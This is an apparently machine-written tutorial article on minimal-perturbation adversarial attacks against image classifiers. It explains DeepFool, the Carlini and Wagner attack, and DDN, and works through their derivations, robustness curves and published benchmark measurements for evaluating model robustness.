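# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks: DeepFool, DDN and the trade-off between speed and accuracy

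## What a minimal perturbation is and how it measures robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a classifier label it wrongly. Most of the research concerns images. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph of a whale may label it a turtle after its pixel values are changed by amounts too small to see. A minimal perturbation is the smallest change that does this. Its size is the distance from the input to the nearest point at which the model errs, and researchers use this distance over many test inputs to measure the model's robustness.

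No formula gives the minimal perturbation for a deep network, so an algorithm, called an attack, has to search for it. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* was for some years the most accurate available for Euclidean distance, but it is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced a faster attack in *DeepFool*, as did Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (DDN). When Rony and colleagues ran all three, DeepFool averaged between 25 and 98 gradient computations per image depending on the dataset, DDN used 100 to 1,000, and the Carlini and Wagner attack averaged between 21,000 and 54,000. Any accuracy the faster attacks lose matters, because an inaccurate attack gives a wrong measurement of the model's robustness.

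All three are white-box attacks: the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients.

### Logits, gradients and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one score for each of $C$ classes. These scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. For images, the $d$ numbers are pixel intensities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$.

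Unlike training, which adjusts a network's weights, an attack keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. The gradient $\nabla_x f_k(x)$ has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which logit $k$ rises as that value increases. One backward pass computes the whole gradient. Because a deep network is not linear, the gradient describes it only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$.

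The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. Crossing it changes the label, so the minimal perturbation is the shortest vector from $x$ to the boundary, extended very slightly because the scores tie on the boundary itself.

A linear classifier with two classes shows this exactly. Suppose an "image" has two pixels and the difference between the two logits is $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5$, with a positive value meaning class A. At $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ the value is 1. The boundary is a straight line, and the shortest route to it runs at a right angle, along the weight vector $w = (3, 4)$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the solution in closed form:

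$$\delta^* = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w = -\frac{1}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.12, -0.16)$$

The minimal perturbation here has length $|g(x)| / \|w\|_2 = 1/5 = 0.2$. A deep network's decision boundary is curved and has no known closed form, which makes minimum-norm attacks difficult.

### Four ways to measure a change

"Smallest" needs a norm. Four are in common use, and for $p \ge 1$ they follow one formula, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ∞, the limit as $p$ grows, is the largest single change. ℓ0 counts how many components changed at all (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck). Here are two perturbations of a four-pixel image:

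| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

By ℓ2 they are the same size. By ℓ0 and ℓ1 the first is smaller, and by ℓ∞ the second is.

The minimal perturbation also depends on the norm. In the two-pixel example, the ℓ∞ solution changes both pixels by the same amount, $|g(x)|/\|w\|_1 = 1/7 \approx 0.143$. *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives this result from Hölder's inequality. The ℓ2 solution changes one pixel by 0.16, so it is not minimal in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 solution changes only the pixel with the larger weight, by 0.25.

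Reported perturbation sizes also depend on how pixels are scaled and counted. Most papers scale pixel values to [0, 1], so an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 means a change of at most eight levels on the 0–255 scale. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once even if all three of its channels change, whereas counting each channel separately would give three.

### The minimisation problem

With the norm fixed, a minimum-norm attack on an input $x$ with true label $y$ tries to solve

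$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The first constraint requires any wrong label. (A targeted attack requires a particular one, which is harder.) The second requires valid pixel values, since a perturbation that makes a pixel brighter than white does not correspond to any image. Definitions vary a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require a change in the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction was right, and their formal statement omits the pixel constraint. They call the minimum perturbation size the robustness of the classifier at $x$. To score a whole classifier, they divide each minimum by the norm of its image and average the results.

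Fixed-budget attacks, the other large family, set a maximum perturbation size ε in advance and search within it for a misclassification, usually by maximizing the model's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and projects the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed region.

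Rony and colleagues explain why the fixed-budget problem is easier than the minimum-norm problem. The fixed-budget constraints concern only the perturbation, so an attack can enforce them by rescaling or clipping. The minimum-norm problem also constrains the model's output, and no simple projection takes an arbitrary image to the nearest misclassified one. Carlini and Wagner replace this constraint with a weighted penalty, but their attack must then search for the right weight.

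### From five distances to a robustness curve

Minimum-norm attacks solve a harder problem than fixed-budget attacks, but they give more information. For each input, a fixed-budget attack shows only whether it found a misclassification within one ε, while a minimum-norm attack returns the distance to the misclassification it found, which gives the result for every ε.

Take five test inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly, and suppose their minimal ℓ2 distances are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε:

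$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\,[\,d(x) > \varepsilon\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set, $d(x)$ is the distance for input $x$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Below 0.4 all five inputs stay correctly classified, so robust accuracy is 100%. It drops to 80% at 0.4, 60% at 0.6, 40% at 0.8, 20% at 1.2 and zero at 2.0. These steps form the robustness curve. An input that the model gets wrong before any attack has distance 0, so the curve of a real model starts at its ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve equals the mean distance, which is 1.0 here.

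*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the same procedure of sorting the distances and then sweeping a threshold across them. With a fixed-budget attack, the straightforward way to draw the curve is to rerun the attack for every ε, though a binary search on each input reduces the computation.

When two models' curves cross, which model looks better depends on the ε the evaluator picks. RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, at one fixed ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) repeated AutoAttack at other values of ε, and 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm.

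### Why every attack gives an upper bound

So far the distances have been the true minima. A real attack returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it managed to find, and nothing guarantees that a smaller one does not exist. If an attack finds a valid misclassified image at distance 0.9, the true minimum is at most 0.9. It may be 0.6. It cannot be 1.1, because the image at 0.9 is there to refute it. Writing $\delta^*(x)$ for the true minimal perturbation:

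$$d(x) \ \ge\ \|\delta^*(x)\|_p \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho(\varepsilon) \ \ge\ \rho^*(\varepsilon) \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon,$$

where $\rho^*$ is the curve that the true minima would give. Attack errors therefore never cancel out. A thermometer with random faults reads high on some days and low on others, and averaging helps. Averaging over more inputs does nothing for a weak attack, since every miss pushes the score the same way and makes the model look more robust than it is. (Which inputs happen to be in the test set is a separate source of error, and that one can go either way.)

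Suppose a weaker attack runs on the same five inputs. For the three easiest, it returns perturbations of size 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, each 50% too large. It finds no adversarial perturbation for the other two.

| ε | True robust accuracy | Robust accuracy from the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 40% |

At ε = 0.8 the model appears twice as robust as it is. The weaker attack's output alone does not show this error, because a model that really was that robust could have produced the same column.

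The bound depends on the adversarial image being valid. An implementation that doesn't clip pixels to [0, 1] can return a distance below the true minimum. A subtler problem is that image files store 256 levels per channel, so rounding may move an image that barely crosses the boundary back to the original side. Rony and colleagues avoid this by rounding to 256 levels in every iteration of DDN.

Every valid result is an upper bound, so running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each input can only improve the estimate. A lower bound on the distance requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius. Carlini and colleagues call such proofs preferable where they are available, but note that verifying even a modestly sized network is often computationally intractable. As a result, most models have only the upper bound from attacks.

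### Success, size and cost

A minimum-norm attack's success rate is the share of inputs for which it finds an adversarial perturbation of any size. This should be 100%, because with no limit on size an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a lower rate as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. Papers on fixed-budget attacks use the same term for the share of inputs broken within ε, which *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines as one minus robust accuracy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) instead divides by the number of inputs the model originally classified correctly, which gives a different figure whenever the model misclassifies some unperturbed inputs.

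Many papers summarise perturbation size by the mean norm over successful attacks, which can make a weaker attack look better. In the five-input example, an exact attack has a mean of (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.0) / 5 = 1.0. The weaker attack does worse on every input but has a lower mean, (0.6 + 0.9 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.9, because it fails on the two hardest inputs and the mean excludes them.

Two attacks can have similar mean perturbation sizes but very different success rates. Rony and colleagues ran targeted attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for each digit recorded the target class on which the attack did worst. With 100 iterations each, the Carlini and Wagner attack had a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.61 and DDN had 2.60, but DDN succeeded on every digit and the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 31.7% of them.

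A median that includes the failures is much harder to distort. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) assigns 0 to an input that the model already misclassifies and infinity to one on which the attack fails. The median is then the ε at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. In the example it is 0.8 for the exact attack and 1.2 for the weaker one, which ranks them correctly. Rony and colleagues instead assign each failure a finite penalty, the distance from the image to a uniform grey one. Their untargeted MNIST results for DeepFool illustrate the effect of failures, with a success rate of 75.4%, a mean of 1.97 over the successes, and a median of 2.29 with the failures included. The median gives no information about the harder half of the inputs, so the full curve is needed to assess them.

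Papers also measure computation differently. Scionis and colleagues, like AttackBench, count each forward or backward pass through the model as one query, so an ordinary gradient step takes two. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, and Rony and colleagues count gradient computations. A run of 1,000 gradient steps is therefore 1,000 queries in one paper and 2,000 in another.

Running time includes work that query counts leave out. On one CIFAR-10 model, Pintor and colleagues measured 24 milliseconds per query for DDN and 84 for FAB, an attack that solves a projection problem at each step. But running time also depends on the hardware and the implementation. Rony and colleagues gave no running time for DeepFool because the implementation they used processed images one at a time on a CPU, while the other attacks ran in batches on a GPU.

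### Why Euclidean distance

DDN works only in ℓ2, and DeepFool was first developed for it, although ℓ2 poorly describes what a real attacker would do to an image. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter can crop it, rotate it or paste something over a corner, and has no reason to care about the Euclidean length of the change. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) concede in *SuperDeepFool* that the threat is unrealistic for images, but defend ℓ2 as a basic case that can be studied both theoretically and experimentally. The length of the minimal ℓ2 perturbation is the ordinary geometric distance to the decision boundary, so it also gives information about the boundary's shape. Carlini and colleagues argue, for all of these norms, that robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model without the first almost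 certainly lacks the second. On that view, a small ℓ2 distance is strong evidence that a model is insecure, while a large one is only weak evidence that it is secure.

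## DeepFool: treating the classifier as linear, one step at a time

DeepFool replaced a much slower attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and searched for them with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ chosen in advance, their attack solves

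$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in label $l$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the perturbation is penalised. If $c$ is too large, the optimiser hardly changes the image and the label stays the same. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser reaches label $l$ but changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the optimisation with different values of $c$ and, as Carlini and Wagner describe it, searches for the value that gives the closest adversarial example.

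The L-BFGS attack worked on every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. On two small MNIST networks, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. They note that the method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), but a network's loss is not, so the result is approximate. The attack is also slow because it runs a separate optimisation for every value of $c$.

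Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based DeepFool on the linear classifier, for which a formula gives the minimal perturbation. DeepFool applies that formula repeatedly, without a penalty or a search over $c$.

### From a linear classifier to a network

Take a linear two-class classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, which assigns one class when $f$ is positive and the other when it is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ reaches the boundary when $w^\top(x+\delta) + b = 0$, which is the same as $w^\top \delta = -f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of a given length can change the score only so much: $|w^\top \delta| \le \|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary must therefore satisfy

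$$\|\delta\|_2 \ \ge\ \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Equality holds only when $\delta$ is parallel to $w$. Writing $\delta = t\,w$ and solving $t\,\|w\|_2^2 = -f(x)$ for $t$ gives the minimal perturbation, $\delta^* = -f(x)\,w / \|w\|_2^2$. This formula gave the distance of 0.2 in the earlier two-pixel example.

A deep network is not linear, but close to any point $x_i$ its gradient gives a linear approximation, $f(x_i + r) \approx f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)^\top r$. The gradient, $g_i = \nabla f(x_i)$, now plays the part of $w$, and the same formula gives the shortest step to the place where the approximation equals zero:

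$$r_i = -\,f(x_i)\; \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2^2}, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i .$$

DeepFool takes this step and then checks the label with the real network. If the label has not changed, it computes the gradient at the new point and steps again. Once the label changes, the loop stops, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The formula sets both the direction and the length of each step, so the user has no step size to tune. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the method amounts to gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

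### One step by hand

Let the classifier be $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 - x_2^2$, with a positive score meaning the original class, and let the input be the origin. The score there is 1. The gradient is $(-1,\; -0.5 - 2x_2)$, which equals $(-1, -0.5)$ at the origin and has squared length 1.25. The first step is

$$r_0 = -\frac{1}{1.25}\,(-1, -0.5) = (0.8,\ 0.4), \qquad \|r_0\|_2 = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894 .$$

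At (0.8, 0.4) the linear approximation, $1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$, is exactly zero. The real score is −0.16, because the approximation omits the term $-x_2^2$. This negative score means the label has changed, so the loop stops after one step, although the nearest boundary point is only about 0.69 from the origin.

DeepFool then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02. The extra 2% is unnecessary in this example, where it lengthens the perturbation to 0.912, but it is needed when the steps approach the boundary without crossing it. If the last term had the opposite sign, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 + x_2^2$, the first step would be the same but would land at a score of +0.16, still in the original class. The second and third steps, of lengths 0.153 and 0.0019, would bring the score to about 0.00000015. The score would keep shrinking but never reach zero, so in exact arithmetic the loop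 would run forever. Lengthening the perturbation by 2% after the third step takes the score to about −0.017, on the other side of the boundary.

### Choosing between many classes

With $C$ classes, the current label has a boundary with each of the other $C-1$. Let $\hat{y}$ be the label the model gave the original image. For every other class $k$, DeepFool computes the difference in logits and the difference in gradients at the current point:

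$$f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_i), \qquad w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{y}}(x_i).$$

By the two-class formula, the linearised boundary with class $k$ lies at distance $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $\hat{l}$ with the smallest distance and steps to its boundary:

$$r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_2^2}\; w'_{\hat{l}} .$$

The minus sign has gone because $w'_{\hat{l}}$ already points in the direction that raises the new class's logit relative to the old one.

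The nearest boundary isn't always the one with the second most likely class. Suppose a network labels an image "cat", and the logit for "dog" is 1 lower than the logit for "cat" while the logit for "truck" is 2 lower. If the gradient difference has length 2 for "dog" and 10 for "truck", the "dog" boundary is at distance 0.5 and the "truck" boundary is at distance 0.2, so DeepFool steps towards "truck".

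This rule is exact for a linear classifier with many classes. The region with one label is a polyhedron, and the label changes as soon as the perturbation crosses any face, so the size of the minimal perturbation is the distance to the nearest face. For a network, DeepFool recomputes every distance after each step, so the class it moves towards can change. The loop also stops at any change of label, even to a class it was not moving towards. DeepFool as published therefore works only as an untargeted attack. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists this restriction among DeepFool's properties.

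The multi-class rule also determines how much computation DeepFool needs. One backward pass gives the gradient of one logit, so each iteration needs $C$ passes, which means ten on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The documentation of ARES, another library of attacks, therefore describes DeepFool as applicable only to tasks with few classes. CleverHans reduces the computation by considering only the ten highest-scoring classes by default, including the current one, so three iterations on ImageNet take 30 gradients instead of 3,000. If the nearest boundary belongs to a class outside those ten, the attack does not consider it and may return a larger perturbation, but the size of that perturbation is still a valid upper bound on the minimum.

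CleverHans also fills in some details that the published algorithm omits. It clips the image to the valid pixel range after every step, stops after at most 50 iterations even if the label has not changed, and adds 0.00001 to each logit difference so that a point exactly on the boundary still moves. After the final 2% overshoot it clips the image again but does not recheck the label, so the user has to.

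Published gradient counts vary with the network and the implementation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured averages of 14 gradients on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, 23 on a normally trained ImageNet network and 43 on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks.

### Other norms

Only the inequality in the derivation is specific to Euclidean distance. For a general ℓp norm, Hölder's inequality takes its place: $|w^\top \delta| \le \|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, where $q = p/(p-1)$. The distance to each linearised boundary becomes $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_q$, and the step becomes

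$$r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_q^q}\; |w'_{\hat{l}}|^{\,q-1} \odot \text{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. With $p = 2$ this is the earlier rule. With $p = \infty$, $q$ equals 1 and every component moves by the same amount, as in the two-pixel example.

For ℓ1, the step changes only the component with the largest gradient. This rule appears in Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, a mathematical paper that does not concern neural networks. They note that a few such steps from zero give a sparse solution, one with few nonzero components. Here is the first step from the origin in each norm, for the original example $f = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 - x_2^2$:

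| Norm | First step | Size in that norm | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.894 | −0.16 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.667 | −0.444 |

The ℓ1 step lands exactly on the boundary, where the two classes tie, so it needs the overshoot to change the label.

### Newton's method and the speed of DeepFool

The two-class version of DeepFool is Newton's method for solving $f(x) = 0$. For a function of one variable, Newton's method follows the tangent line to zero and repeats from there. An image has thousands of variables, so the linear approximation to $f$ is zero along a whole hyperplane, and DeepFool chooses the point on it closest to the current one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this version of Newton's method was already known as the normal flow method.

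Newton's method is fast because each step is at most proportional to the square of the one before. To derive this, let $s_n = \|x_{n+1} - x_n\|_2$ be the length of step $n$, and make two assumptions about the region through which the steps pass:

- The gradient is β-Lipschitz: between two points a distance $t$ apart, it changes by at most $\beta t$. A small β means that the function is nearly linear.
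- The gradient's length is at least ζ everywhere, so the function never goes flat.

By construction, the linear approximation is zero at the end of each step, $f(x_n) + \nabla f(x_n)^\top r_n = 0$. The real score at $x_{n+1}$ is therefore entirely the error of the approximation. Integrating the change in the gradient along the step bounds that error:

$$|f(x_{n+1})| = \left| \int_0^1 \big[\nabla f(x_n + t\,r_n) - \nabla f(x_n)\big]^\top r_n \, dt \right| \ \le\ \int_0^1 \beta\, t\, s_n \cdot s_n \, dt = \frac{\beta}{2}\, s_n^2 .$$

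The next step has length $|f(x_{n+1})|$ divided by the length of the gradient there, which is at least ζ. Hence

$$s_{n+1} = \frac{|f(x_{n+1})|}{\|\nabla f(x_{n+1})\|_2} \ \le\ \frac{\beta}{2\zeta}\, s_n^2 .$$

If we multiply both sides by β/2ζ and write $a_n = (\beta/2\zeta)\,s_n$, we get $a_{n+1} \le a_n^2$. Starting from $a_0 = 0.5$, the next three values are at most 0.25, 0.063 and 0.004. In the example with the flipped sign, β is 2 and ζ is 1, so the bound is $s_{n+1} \le s_n^2$. After a first step of 0.894, the second can be at most 0.8, and it is 0.153. The third can then be at most 0.023, and it is 0.0019.

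The argument needs $a_0 < 1$, since squaring a number above 1 makes it larger. The first step is no longer than $|f(x_0)|/\zeta$, so it is enough that

$$\delta_0 = \frac{\beta\,|f(x_0)|}{2\zeta^2} < 1 .$$

The steps must also stay inside the region where the assumptions hold. Polyak and Tremba prove convergence when $\delta_0 < 1$ and the assumptions hold within a distance of $(2\zeta/\beta)(\delta_0 + \delta_0^2 + \delta_0^4 + \delta_0^8 + \dots)$ from the start. The *SuperDeepFool* paper gives a version of this argument, but the condition in its Proposition 1 is best ignored because it compares a distance with the square of a distance and does not match the condition in the paper's proof.

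These conditions are local, because they require a score that is already small relative to the slope and the curvature. Polyak and Tremba also analyse a damped version, which shortens the step when the score is large and converges from any starting point if the two assumptions hold everywhere. DeepFool always takes the full step. This is less risky for an attack, because a step that overshoots the boundary usually changes the label and ends the search, though with a larger perturbation.

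Many networks do not satisfy the first assumption because they use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. This makes the network linear in pieces. The gradient jumps where two pieces meet, so no finite β exists. Within one piece, however, the linear approximation is exact, and a single DeepFool step reaches the boundary if it stays inside the piece. For functions with such kinks, Pinta (2025) proves in *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* that the distance to the set of solutions shrinks super-linearly, meaning that it is multiplied at each step by a factor that tends to zero. But the theorem requires a start near that set and several geometric conditions, which can fail where the boundary itself has a kink.

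In practice, DeepFool takes so few steps that a theory of long-run convergence can explain only part of its speed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it needed fewer than three iterations, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report fewer than four on later image classifiers. One or two steps can suffice only if the linear approximation is good over the whole distance from the image to the boundary, which is plausible when that distance is very small. DeepFool also saves computation by stopping at the first misclassified point instead of searching for a closer one.

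### Reaching the boundary at the wrong point

The convergence argument proves that the steps reach the boundary, but not that they reach the boundary point nearest the original image, which is what the minimal perturbation requires. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the current linear approximation of the boundary, but the sum of several such steps need not be the shortest route from the original image to the boundary. In the flipped-sign example, the steps converge to a boundary point 1.013 from the origin, while the nearest boundary point is 0.959 away. This happens even though all the assumptions hold and the steps shrink as fast as the theory predicts.

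Polyak and Tremba likewise note that the equation generally has many solutions, and that they cannot guarantee their method constructs the one closest to the starting point. They leave an algorithm for finding the closest solution to future research. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that the minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, but that the convergence result does not constrain the angle at which DeepFool's perturbation meets it.

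Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that finding the minimal perturbation is NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier. No known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the network grows, and one is unlikely to be found.

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described DeepFool as a greedy algorithm that "is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". They reported that the perturbations they saw in practice were very small and, based on comparisons with other attacks, believed them to be good approximations of the minimum.

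### The original measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the L-BFGS attack on two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the image, followed by the time per image on a 2015 MacBook Pro. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and NIN (Network in Network) is a larger one.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS attack |
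|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 0.05 s | 0.39 in 0.01 s | 0.12 in over 2 s |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 0.22 s | 0.13 in 0.05 s | 0.039 in over 7 s |

DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than the L-BFGS attack on every network, and its perturbations were also smaller. The L-BFGS perturbations were about 4% larger on NIN and 30% larger on the CIFAR-10 LeNet, where the difference was greatest.

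FGSM was four to six times faster than DeepFool, but its perturbations were roughly four to five times as large. On two ImageNet networks, they were 13 times as large (CaffeNet) and 25 times as large (GoogLeNet). DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged about one five-hundredth (0.0019) of the image's norm.

The comparison with FGSM is not quite fair, because FGSM does not minimize the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for each network, the smallest that made it misclassify 90% of the images, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. FGSM also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm but makes the perturbation larger than necessary in ℓ2. When the researchers repeated the comparison in ℓ∞, using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, the gap narrowed, with FGSM's perturbations about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

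These results are now mainly of historical interest. They predate the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the networks are old and were not trained to resist attacks.

The same paper contains an early warning that imprecise attacks can give misleading results about robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained NIN further on FGSM examples (they also tried DeepFool examples, which made networks more robust) and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and FGSM after each extra pass through the training data. The training appeared to have a much larger effect when they measured it with FGSM than with DeepFool. The FGSM measurements also missed a loss of robustness after the first pass.

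In that experiment DeepFool served as the accurate measurement because it had found the smallest perturbations of the three attacks. Nobody had compared its perturbations with the true minima, so the warning also applied to DeepFool.

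## DDN: separating the direction of a perturbation from its size

Carlini and Wagner soon showed, using a more accurate attack, that DeepFool's perturbations were often far from minimal. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the mean ℓ2 norm was 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their attack. The means were 2.11 and 1.36 on MNIST, and 0.85 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Their attack's norms are also only upper bounds on the minimum, so DeepFool's mean on the CIFAR-10 network was at least five times too large.

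Carlini and Wagner's attack was more accurate than earlier ℓ2 attacks but, by their estimate, typically 10 to 100 times slower. Two years later, Rony and colleagues designed DDN to find perturbations about as small with far fewer gradient computations. They removed the search for a penalty weight, which takes up most of the computation in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

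Carlini and Wagner replace the misclassification constraint with a penalty on the margin, which is the amount by which the true label's logit exceeds the highest of the others:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x').$$

The margin is positive while the label is right and negative once it is wrong. For an untargeted attack the penalised problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(m(x+\delta),\, 0\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

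The first term pulls the image towards the original and the second pushes it towards the boundary. The constant $c$ multiplies the second term and so sets the balance between them. In the L-BFGS attack, $c$ multiplied the size of the perturbation instead, so large and small values had the opposite effects. An optional setting, κ, makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen amount, but Carlini and Wagner set it to zero when they want the smallest perturbation.

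To keep pixels valid, they optimise a new variable $u$ instead of δ and set $x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the image always lies between 0 and 1, so Adam can run without clipping. Clipping after each step would disturb Adam because it carries momentum from one step to the next.

The choice of penalty matters more than the treatment of pixel limits. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best, the margin, and the worst, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a class, and earlier work had suggested it most often. It does badly because the gradient of a probability-based penalty changes enormously during the search. In one of Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$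 at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so a single $c$ can work for the whole search.

Working with logits also let the Carlini and Wagner attack succeed on every image against networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that had appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits roughly 80 times larger, which made the softmax output so extreme that its gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks that relied on that gradient could no longer update the image.

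### Why every image needs its own penalty weight

A linear classifier shows what $c$ has to be. Suppose the margin is $m$ at the original image and changes by $w^\top \delta$ under a perturbation δ. As long as the margin stays positive, the penalised objective is $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,(m + w^\top\delta)$, and its gradient is $2\delta + c\,w$. Setting this to zero gives

$$\delta = -\frac{c}{2}\, w, \qquad \text{where the margin is} \quad m - \frac{c}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

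The margin reaches zero only if

$$c \ \ge\ \frac{2m}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

With a smaller $c$, the optimum lies short of the boundary, so more iterations won't help. In the two-pixel classifier from the first section, $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.5$, the margin at (0.5, 0.5) is 1 and $\|w\|_2^2$ is 25, so $c$ must be at least 0.08. With $c = 0.04$, the optimum is a perturbation of (−0.06, −0.08), which reaches halfway to the boundary. For an input at (0.9, 0.9), the margin is 3.8 and the threshold rises to 0.304. Multiplying both logits by 100 would leave every label and every minimal perturbation unchanged but divide both thresholds by 100.

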